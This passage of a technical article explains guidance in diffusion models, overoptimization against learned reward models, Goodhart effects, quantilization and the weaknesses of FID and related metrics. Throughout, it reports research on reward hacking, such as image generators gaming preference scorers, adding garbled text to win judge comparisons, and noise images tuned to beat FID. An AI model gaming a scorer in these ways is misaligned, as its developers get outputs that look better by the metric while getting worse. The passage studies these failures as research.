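Guidance without a classifier also answered the concern that classifier guidance might have improved FID and the Inception Score partly because the classifier's gradient fooled the network used to compute them. It too produced very high-quality images, so its success doesn't depend on fooling that network with a classifier's gradient.

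The difference between the two gradients still acts as a classifier, and strong guidance magnifies its errors. If the two gradients have independent errors of equal size, the guided gradient's error at w = 7.5 is about ten times as large as either gradient's. Errors that both gradients share do not grow, because they cancel in the difference.

The formula also extrapolates. Suppose the network's estimate of a clean pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At w = 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, brighter than any pixel can be. This helps explain why strongly guided pictures have garish colours. In *Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that high guidance strengths cause oversaturation, unnatural textures and distorted object structure. In *CFG++*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024) also report less varied samples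 and sudden colour shifts in the first few steps.

Past a certain point, stronger guidance can make pictures match their prompts less well. When Jia and colleagues raised the guidance strength for Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, from 1 to 7.5, the CLIP score for agreement with the prompt rose from 30.8 to 34.1, but at 15 it fell to 33.6. Most text-to-image systems use a constant strength of about 7.5, according to *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet and colleagues, 2026).

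### Keeping strong guidance near the data

Chung and colleagues blamed the extrapolation and changed both parts of the DDIM step, which estimates the clean image and then adds back slightly less noise than it removed. Their method, CFG++, estimates the clean image by blending the estimates made with and without the prompt, using a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the pixel example, the result would stay between 0.5 and 0.6. CFG++ then adds noise back using the prediction made without the prompt.

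The researchers matched each λ to the standard strength that gave the most similar images, then compared FID on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Standard strength | Matching λ | FID, standard guidance | FID, CFG++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 13.84 | 12.75 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 15.08 | 14.95 |
| 7.5 | 0.6 | 17.71 | 17.47 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 20.01 | 19.34 |
| 12.5 | 1.0 | 21.23 | 20.88 |

CFG++ was better in every row, but mostly by a small margin, and its FID still rose by almost two thirds from the weakest setting to the strongest. Chung and colleagues also show that standard guidance can reproduce CFG++ exactly if its strength follows a particular schedule during sampling, so a λ below 1 doesn't mean the steering is weak. The method helped more in some other tasks, such as sharpening faces blurred by motion, where it reduced FID from 91.9 to 65.7.

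Jia and colleagues change the direction of the push. Let d be the difference between the gradients with and without the prompt, and let n be a vector of length 1 along the gradient without it. They take n as a rough guide to the direction that leads off the data manifold, and replace d with

d − 0.9 (n · d) n

This reduces the part of the push along n to a tenth of its size and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a push of 3 along n and 4 at right angles to it becomes 0.3 and 4. A second rule, Auto-MOG, sets the strength at each step in proportion to the size of the unguided gradient. The table gives FID results for both rules and for APG, an earlier method that removes the part of the push aligned with the unguided prediction.

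| Model | Strength of standard guidance | Standard | CFG++ | APG | Auto-MOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 | 12.45 | 9.34 | 8.78 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 8.65 | 6.12 | 4.94 | 4.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.53 | 24.10 | 22.21 | 21.55 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 22.29 | 22.80 | 22.35 | 21.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4.5 | 22.13 | 20.50 | 18.90 | 18.10 |
| FLUX.1 | 4 | 20.80 | 19.42 | 18.15 | 17.84 |

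Except on Stable Diffusion XL, APG had already achieved most of the improvement over standard guidance. The guidance strength of 15 used for that model put standard guidance at a disadvantage. In a smaller test, standard guidance at 7.5 had an FID of 25.9, compared with 25.1 for Auto-MOG. In 2,960 comparisons, 37 participants chose Auto-MOG's corrected pictures over those from standard guidance 62% of the time. In the other comparisons, experts sometimes found Auto-MOG's fur and grass too smooth, and some users liked the saturated colours of standard guidance for fantasy scenes.

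The correction depends on a single direction, n, which comes from the diffusion model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can hold samples to the wrong surface where the model's gradient is wrong, and that treating only one direction as off-manifold is a simplification. The data manifold is so thin that nearly all directions lead off it, and the correction does not weaken a push at right angles to n. Raising the penalty on n from 10 to 50 did not help, because the pictures then followed their prompts less well.

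Other methods adjust the strength as sampling proceeds. Koulischer and colleagues report that early guidance greatly reduces variety and late guidance is largely unnecessary, which fits the two-class example, where nearly all the overshoot happens early. Their own method assumes that a share π of the learned class distribution is correct and that the rest is the general distribution of images. Unlike tilting, this kind of mixing gives the same result before and after adding noise. Correcting for it gives a strength of

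P / (P − (1 − π))

where P is the probability of the class given the current image, divided by its probability beforehand. With π = 0.9, the strength is 1.01 for an image with P = 10 and 2 for one with P = 0.2. On ImageNet, this did much better than constant guidance and about as well as simply limiting guidance to the middle steps.

Pokle and colleagues train a small network to choose the guidance strength. A discriminator learns to tell guided images from real ones at the same noise level, and the small network learns to choose strengths that make the two indistinguishable. A reward such as the CLIP score keeps the images close to their prompts, and a penalty discourages high strengths. They report better results than with constant guidance, but the strength is now optimized against a learned discriminator and reward.

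Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, found that steering towards a fixed class can itself cause overshooting when the starting noise suits another class. Their method steers each step towards whichever class the classifier currently gives the highest probability. They tested it on a model trained on pictures that each contained only one kind of shape, and counted generated pictures that mixed shapes. Ordinary classifier guidance reduced these errors by 11%, and the new method by 74%. On photographs of hands, the reductions in anatomical errors were 18% and 45%. Someone who needs a particular class can't use the method directly because it may settle on another, but it can choose among finer types within the class.

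None of these methods corrects the signal, so features that a classifier learned wrongly still steer the image. The interval example also shows that samples can stay within the data's range but lose nearly all their variety.

### Classifiers trained only on clean images

Training a classifier on noisy images takes time and data, and many useful classifiers already exist for clean ones. A common workaround, known as training-free guidance and described in *GUIDE* (2024), is to apply an existing classifier to the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image. The classifier's gradient is then backpropagated through that estimate to the noisy image.

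The workaround can give the wrong gradient because the estimate averages all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. At a = 0.1 and x = 0 in the two-class example, the noisy input is equally likely to have come from A or B, so the estimate is 0, halfway between their centres. The correct gradient of the log probability of A there is 0.2, but the workaround gives 0.99, about five times too large, even though both the estimate and the clean classifier are exact. With photographs, the early estimates are blurry mixtures that don't look like real photographs. *ExpertGen* (2025) says that this makes the signal unreliable at most steps, and that developers usually compensate with complicated optimization schemes.

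Such classifiers also tend to have adversarial gradients. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) compared images made from random backgrounds using only classifier gradients. The results suggest that ordinary classifiers are more prone to this problem than classifiers trained on noisy images. The paper relates the difference to smoothness, meaning how quickly a classifier's output can change as the image changes. Training on noise makes the output change more gradually. In the two-class example, the steepest slope of the probability is 1 for clean inputs and 0.1 at a = 0.1. Less smooth guidance also needs more sampling steps to reach the same accuracy.

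An ordinary classifier's gradient consists largely of tiny changes to many pixels, according to the linear account of adversarial examples. The diffusion model may remove some of these changes at the next step, but guidance then adds them back.

Noise training doesn't remove the problem entirely, since random noise is a much milder test than a deliberate search for errors. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) therefore trained the guiding classifier adversarially, so that its gradient would add features that people associate with the class. *DiffAug* (2023) instead trained the guiding classifier on denoised images as well as noisy ones. It notes that classifiers trained only with added noise often underfit, which lowers their accuracy.

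## Choosing how hard to optimize

Anyone who optimizes an output against a learned scorer has to choose how hard to optimize as well as what to maximize. They can control this through the guidance strength, the number of candidates a search considers, or the point at which they stop fine-tuning a generator. Most of the careful measurements come from language models. Their developers train a scorer called a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then optimize responses against its score.

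### Best-of-n selection and KL penalties

Best-of-n selection draws n samples from a generator and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator stays the same, and increasing n optimizes harder. To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers use KL divergence to measure how far each method moves the outputs from the generator's original distribution. For a new distribution q and the original p, the KL divergence is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over samples x from q.

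For best-of-n, let u be the share of ordinary outputs that score below a given one. Across ordinary samples, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples it has density n × u^(n−1), and the average of ln u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Researchers had long treated it as exact. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as is usually the case with images.

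Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights instead. To limit the change, developers often subtract a penalty and maximize

average score − β × KL divergence from the original generator

The best solution has a density proportional to p(x) × e^(score/β), a tilted distribution like the one guidance is meant to sample from. A smaller β means more optimization pressure.

If the scores of ordinary outputs follow a standard normal distribution, raising the average score by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats from the ordinary distribution. Picking the best of 1,000 samples produces a divergence of about 5.9 nats and raises the average score by 3.24, close to the maximum of 3.44 for that divergence. A gain of 10 would require at least 50 nats, and best-of-n would need about 10²³ samples to reach it. The number of samples needed keeps best-of-n from going very far.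 Fine-tuning and gradient searches don't have this limit because they can change the outputs directly.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimization pressure increases. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" scorer in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy scorers on 90% of those labels. They then optimized responses against a proxy and checked the results with the gold scorer.

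The proxy's score kept going up, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Under that formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence.

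Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Making the generator larger did not much change where the gold score peaked, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe number of nats for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

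At any given divergence, a generator trained with the widely used KL penalty had about the same gold score as one trained without it. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like stopping it early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings, including newer methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the quality of these methods' outputs by GPT-4's judgments and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency to produce long answers did not prevent the decline in quality.

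The 2022 experiments did not yield a clear rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and the scorer learns from M comparisons. The average gain from optimizing within a budget of K nats is then at most

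σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. The budget should therefore grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget gives up some of the gain that the data could support, and a larger one risks exploiting the scorer's errors.

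To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), and values of n up to 8,192. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy). A plain ln M fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence that returns diminish steeply. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The trend held when noise flipped a third of the labels. Like Gao and colleagues, they had no human judges, so neither study covers how a gold scorer differs from people.

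### When the error is independent of the value

A simple model helps explain why more optimization pressure sometimes keeps improving outputs and sometimes doesn't. Suppose the measured score U is the true value V plus an error X that is independent of V. If V and X are both standard normal, each contributes half of the score on average, by symmetry. Outputs that score 4 have an average true value of 2, and those that score 10 have an average true value of 5. In this case, called regressional Goodhart, half of the apparent gain is error, but more pressure always helps. Gao and colleagues noted that this model cannot explain their curves, because it never predicts a decline.

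The conclusion depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The table compares a standard normal error with a heavy-tailed Student t error with three degrees of freedom. The true value is standard normal in both cases.

| Measured score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
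|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the average true value of the selected outputs rises at first as the threshold increases, then falls back toward the average for unselected outputs. The probability density at a true value of 10 is about 10²² times lower than at the most common value, while the density at an error of 10 is only about 1,200 times lower than at zero error. Almost every output that scores 10 therefore combines an ordinary true value with a large error. Independent error alone can produce this rise and fall, but it cannot make outputs selected above a threshold worse on average than random ones.

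### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which discourages outputs the original generator would rarely produce, can fail completely to prevent this. If the scores of the original generator's outputs are heavy-tailed, an altered generator can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero.

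The proof works by raising the probability of a few extreme outputs and leaving the rest almost unchanged. In the heavy-tailed example above, suppose one output in 1,000 now has an error above 10,000. The average score rises by about 15, with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. With standard normal scores, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112 nats. The other 999 outputs are no better or worse than before, so the true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but they mean only that the optimization has achieved nothing.

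The theorem shows that such generators exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit.

In tests for heavy tails, two open reward models for language mostly gave scores that were close to normally distributed. The tests also included a search for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found worse cases.

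An advantage of maximizing a class probability instead of a raw score is that a probability is bounded, so it can't have heavy tails. Each output's probability is at most 1, so rare extreme outputs cannot dominate the average. Bounding the score can do harm when the true value is heavy-tailed. In Kwa and colleagues' example, capping a trading program's rewards gives it no incentive to avoid very large losses.

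The main objection to this analysis is that errors and values are rarely independent. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and suggest that dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Their counterexample shows that optimization can fail to raise the true value much even when the error is light-tailed and unbiased. The true value is standard normal, and the error averages zero at every true value, but only outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error. However high the threshold is, nearly all the outputs that pass it are ordinary ones with large positive errors, so their average true value never gets far above 1.

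The dependence is even stronger for fooling images. They are unlike anything in the training data, which makes the classifier's error large and also makes the images worthless to a person. Optimizing harder can then make the result worse than a random photograph, as in extremal Goodhart. Checking the tails of a scorer on ordinary outputs would not reveal this.

### Searching for better images

Image generators provide a test closer to this problem, since their developers now optimize against learned scorers. HPSv2, PickScore and the Aesthetic Score estimate how much people will like a picture, CLIPScore measures how well it matches the prompt, and ImageReward combines both. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such scorers are vulnerable because each was designed to capture only part of what makes an image good.

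In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-n to the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev on 200 varied prompts. Their budget allowed about 96 candidates per prompt, or at most 3.6 nats. They then rated the chosen images with all the scorers and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that graded each image from 0 to 100. The combined scorer in the last row averaged each image's rank on the other three.

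| Scorer used to choose | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Choosing images by the Aesthetic Score made them match their prompts slightly less well, and choosing by CLIPScore made them slightly less attractive. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". The damage was small, and the Gemini grade rose in every case. They attribute this to the unchanged generator, which could still produce only the kinds of image it had learned. No people judged the results, so the last column depends on another learned model.

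The best scorer depended on the task. On a second set of prompts, which tested whether colours, shapes and textures were correct, choosing by the Aesthetic Score lowered the texture result from 0.63 to 0.58, while ImageReward raised it to 0.74. ImageReward also beat the combined scorer in every category there, because the combined scorer included the Aesthetic Score.

Ma and colleagues chose among images from a smaller ImageNet model using a classifier's raw score for the intended class. The Inception Score improved, but the images became less varied as the search grew. Making small changes to the starting noise reduced variety less than choosing among unrelated samples. On the text prompts, however, these local searches usually raised the target score less.

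Gradient searches over the noise can drift further from real data. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* reports that its basic method sometimes produced high-scoring images that the original model would never have generated. In *MIRA*, Zhai (2025) found that this method drifts further as computation increases, and that a constraint on the image itself kept drift near zero while scores still rose. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) attributes the problem to searching over pixels or latents, which have so many unstructured dimensions that a search can achieve a high score with meaningless noise. Its method adjusts a text embedding instead.

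### Fine-tuning image generators

Fine-tuning has produced the clearest failures. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a generator trained by reinforcement learning against HPSv2. The score kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160, and the images became severely oversaturated. The paper also reports that images drifted towards an unnatural dark style when training used another scorer, UnifiedReward.

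The paper attributes part of the problem to the training method, which generates a group of images for each prompt and divides the differences between their scores by the spread of those scores. Two images with scores of 0.2801 and 0.2803 then produce as strong a training signal as two with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. When all the images in a group are about equally good, the generator learns from meaningless differences. Comparing images in pairs kept the spread larger and reduced this effect.

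Human judges confirmed that such training has drawbacks. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that optimizing for PickScore tended to reduce image quality, and that optimizing for legible text slightly reduced aesthetic appeal. The paper proposes an adversarial reward instead. In the PickScore setting, images produced by training with this reward won up to 70% of human comparisons on quality.

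*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces DAS, a method that aims for the high scores of fine-tuning without changing the generator. DAS targets the same tilted distribution as fine-tuning with a KL penalty, but samples from it instead of training the generator towards it. It denoises several candidate images at once. At each step it nudges them towards a higher predicted score, then copies the promising ones and drops others, based on both the score and how plausible each one is under the original model. The score has little weight at first, when predictions from noisy images are unreliable, and reaches full weight only at the end.

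Kim and colleagues tested DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with either the Aesthetic Score or PickScore as the target, and checked the results with HPSv2 and ImageReward, which the search had not used. DAS matched or exceeded the target scores of fine-tuned models. It did about as well on the unused scorers and on variety as guidance methods, which stay close to the original model but raise the target score less. Kim and colleagues explain that fine-tuning tends to settle on a few peaks of the tilted distribution and miss the others, so accurate sampling preserves more variety.

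Like the improvements to guidance, better sampling does not correct the scorer, so the kinds of images it overrates will still be too common. The two unused scorers may also share mistakes with the target, since all three learned from people's preferences or similar data.

### Stopping early

The easiest protection is to stop before the peak. According to the best-of-n formula, going half the distance to the peak gives three quarters of the maximum gain, with a quarter of the divergence at the peak. Someone unsure where the peak lies can stop well short of it without losing much. Going 1.5 times the distance to the peak loses the same amount, but the decline steepens from there.

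Early stopping requires evidence of when true quality starts to fall, because the optimized score keeps rising. That evidence can come from people or from a judge classifier. It doesn't transfer reliably between setups, because the peak in true quality depends on the scorer, the amount of training data and the optimization method. *Pref-GRPO* reports that HPSv2 failed earlier than UnifiedReward under the same kind of training. A developer who stops early gives up any real improvement beyond the stopping point, including on outputs that the scorer would still have judged correctly.

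### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Quantilization, proposed by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, is another way to limit optimization pressure. A quantilizer ranks a generator's ordinary outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Its divergence from the generator's distribution is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats when it picks from the top 1% (q = 0.01).

A quantilizer is useful because it makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If one ordinary output in a million is a fooling image, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns a fooling image at most once in 10,000 times, however highly the scorer rates it. This limit holds for any tail and any dependence between error and value. A small KL divergence provides no such limit. In the catastrophic example, a divergence of 0.02 nats made some outputs 900 million times as likely.

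Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the starting distribution. Gradient search has no such guarantee. Neither method offers much protection if the starting distribution is poor, since even the highest-scoring 1% of random static samples are still static.

The best fraction to keep also depends on how the errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, the benefit of choosing at random among outputs that score above a threshold vanishes as the threshold rises. In the example with a t-distributed error, the average true value is about 0.9 for the top 10% of outputs, 0.6 for the top 1% and 0.3 for the top 0.1%. With normal errors, a smaller fraction would always be better.

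A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of outputs, so it usually doesn't return the best one. Among 10,000 outputs with standard normal scores, the highest averages 3.85, while a random choice from the top 1% averages 2.67. If the scorer is accurate, that difference is a loss with no benefit in return. A quantilizer can also make any output, however good, at most 1/q times as likely as the generator does. If a generator produces the design someone wants only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will return it at most once in 10,000.

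## Checking whether an optimized output has drifted

An optimized score can keep rising after quality has started to fall, so checking for drift requires evidence the search did not use. That evidence can come from a second classifier, repeated searches at several strengths, comparisons with real images, or people who look at the results.

### A judge classifier

A judge classifier is a second classifier that plays no part in the search. If the search has exploited quirks of the first network, the judge should classify the output differently. To test how often this happens, Nguyen and colleagues evolved 1,000 patterned images for each of two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then ran each network on the other's images. The networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both assigned at least 99% confidence to only 6.1%.

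Checking with a classifier of a different design detected more of the drifted images. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Random agreement among 1,000 classes would be about 0.1%. The networks probably agreed more often than that because they had learned from the same photographs and relied on some of the same patterns.

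A judge that catches about four in five fooling images is useful for checking a single result, but much less useful if someone keeps searching until an image passes. At a pass rate of 20.7%, at least one of ten independent fooling images would pass about 90% of the time.

Adding the judge to the objective does not solve this. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, they had fooling images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average of 90% across three networks requires at least 70% from each, so checking for low confidence on any of the three would have missed those images.

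Unless the judge has an "anything else" class, it also has no output for an image that shows nothing at all.

### A sweep over optimization strength

A sweep repeats the optimization at several strengths and records the target score alongside measures the optimizer did not use. If the target score improves while the other measures get worse, the optimization has gone too far.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, tested DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model for ImageNet pictures, with classifier-free guidance at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. FID was lowest at 2 and rose on either side. It was higher at 1 because the pictures, though varied, were often unrealistic, and higher at 8 because they had lost most of their variety, though they were more realistic. FID measures how far the pictures are from real images, but not in which direction, so a developer could not tell from a rise in FID alone whether to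 strengthen or weaken the guidance.

A sweep also describes settings rather than single images, and it can miss a turning point that falls between two of the strengths tested.

### Distance to real images

FID compares two sets of images through the 2,048 numbers that the Inception network computes for each one:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr[ Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^(1/2) ]

Here μᵣ and μ₉ are the averages for the real and generated images, and Σᵣ and Σ₉ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the numbers vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image produced only one number, FID would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Two sets with the same means and covariances have an FID of 0, even if their images look different.

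Chen exploited this by starting with 512 small noise images and changing their pixels until their Inception averages and covariances matched those of a reference set of photographs. The results were unrecognizable, but they had a better FID (24.7) than a fresh set of real photographs (58.6). This comparison overstates how well the noise does, because the search had matched one particular reference set and 512 images are too few to estimate the covariances well. Against other photographs, the noise would probably score only about as well as real images, which would still be a serious failure of the metric.

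Developers can now train generators to minimize FID directly. Yang, Geng and colleagues reached an FID of 0.72 this way (*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, 2026), compared with 1.68 for real photographs from outside the reference set. In a separate comparison, people preferred real photographs to pictures from the strongest generator tested. Yang and colleagues also measured the same kind of distance with six networks, scaled so that real photographs score 1. When they trained one generator, JiT-H, on the Inception distance alone, its FID improved from 1.97 to 0.72, but its six-network average worsened from 7.66 to 10.18. Training also cut generation from 50 steps to one, which may partly explain the worse average.

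Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, found a single noise pattern that, when added to a generator's pictures, lowered its FID from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was plainly visible. They also tracked a generator over 25,000 steps of training on the Inception distance. That distance improved by 29.4%, while the distance measured with CLIP, which the training did not use, worsened by 8.5%.

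A network left out of training can also show that an improvement is real. When Yang and colleagues trained a smaller generator on distances from three networks at once, its distance under CLIP, which was not one of the three, fell from 23.3 to 9.8, though this was still far from the 1.0 of real photographs.

FID has weaknesses even when nobody optimizes it. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), its bias depends on the generator as well as the number of images, and the numbers it uses are one simple step away from Inception's ImageNet class scores. FID therefore partly measures how Inception classifies the images. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) adds that recognition networks learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice, and that replacing Inception with CLIP or a similar network does not fix this.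 *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID also underrates diffusion models' pictures of faces compared with human judgment.

### Precision, recall and lost variety

Precision measures realism, and recall measures variety. A common method is to draw a ball around each real image in a neural network's feature space, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images.

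Precision or recall alone can be misleading. In Chen's sweep, precision was as high as 0.89 at a strength of 8, but recall fell to 0.025. At a strength of 1, recall averaged 0.75, but precision was only 0.4 to 0.65. Measuring both still doesn't detect copying, because a generator that reproduced the real images exactly would score perfectly on each.

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran six pairs of such measures through simple artificial tests with known answers, and every measure failed many of them. A single real outlier could distort the most common version of precision, because the ball around an outlier is very large. None of the measures reliably detected a difference between two distributions that were far apart in one dimension and identical in many others. This gap is worrying when checking optimized outputs, because a search can push images a long way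 in the one direction that raises the classifier's score and leave the rest unchanged.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures can help compare generators but cannot establish that one is good in absolute terms. Their tests are artificial and may not reflect real data, but they argue that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They accept that an imperfect measure can still be useful.

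### Looking at the images

People can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generator whose win rate rose to 64% under one learned judge and 58% under another. The researchers examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it produced photographic images when the prompt specified another style.

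Inspecting pictures by eye is slow, and someone who sees one convincing picture at a time may not notice that the generator keeps producing the same one. Viewers can also miss small differences when they see many pictures together. In a test described in *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), viewers shown collages of 36 generated faces could hardly tell a slow generator's output from a faster one's, although the two had different FIDs. Such a difference may not matter if the pictures are only for people to look at.

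### Three ways to predict a clean image

*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) combines all these checks to study training-free guidance, which applies an ordinary classifier to the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image. If that estimate is inaccurate, the classifier receives the wrong input.

Lee and Lee describe a noisy image as z = t x + (1 − t) ε, where x is the clean image and ε is noise. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 0 and ends at t = 1. Developers train diffusion models to predict one of three quantities, and the choice affects how errors carry over into the estimate of x.

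| Prediction target | Estimate of the clean image | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε | (z − (1 − t) × prediction) / t | (1 − t)/t × prediction error |
| Velocity, x − ε | z + (1 − t) × prediction | (1 − t) × prediction error |
| Clean image, x | the prediction itself | prediction error |

At t = 0.05, the factor (1 − t)/t is 19, so an error in the predicted noise becomes 19 times as large in the estimated image, while an error in the predicted velocity is multiplied by 0.95. Guidance has to act in these early steps to be effective, when the diffusion model's pull towards real images is weakest. Lee and Lee prove that the bound on the accumulated error from noise prediction grows without limit as sampling starts closer to t = 0, unless the network's errors shrink towards zero there. They cite evidence that the errors don't shrink this way.

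These factors do not explain why predicting the clean image should work better than predicting velocity, because velocity would have about half the accumulated bound if the prediction errors were equal and constant. Lee and Lee therefore also rely on the size of the errors. They argue that prediction errors grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, and that noise varies in every dimension of the image space while real images vary in far fewer. Using Pope and colleagues' estimates of 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, they calculate that noise-prediction errors are 68 to 87 times as large as clean-image errors. Those estimates are probably too low, so the true gap should be smaller.

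### The crossed-lines test

Lee and Lee trained small networks that differed only in their prediction target. The data were points near two crossed lines on a plane, one line per class, and they placed this plane in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. They then used a classifier to guide 10,000 samples towards one line. They counted a sample as on the manifold if its distance from that line was within the range that covers 95% of real points.

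| Dimensions of the space | Clean-image prediction | Velocity prediction | Noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96.2% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 76.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 91.9% | 58.5% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 43.7% | 9.1% |
| 512 | 93.3% | 21.5% | 0.5% |

Checking only the classifier's predictions would have missed much of this drift. In 128 dimensions, the classifier assigned 99.5% of the velocity model's samples to the target class, but fewer than half were on the manifold. A version with two curved arcs gave the same order in 512 dimensions, at 85.8%, 11.2% and 0.0%.

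The test is cleaner than any possible with photographs, but Lee and Lee ran each setting only once, and they do not explain why clean-image prediction did worse in 128 dimensions than in 512. They also measured distances after projecting the samples back onto the original plane, so a sample that had drifted out of the plane could still count as on the manifold.

### Guiding pictures towards 143 species of bird

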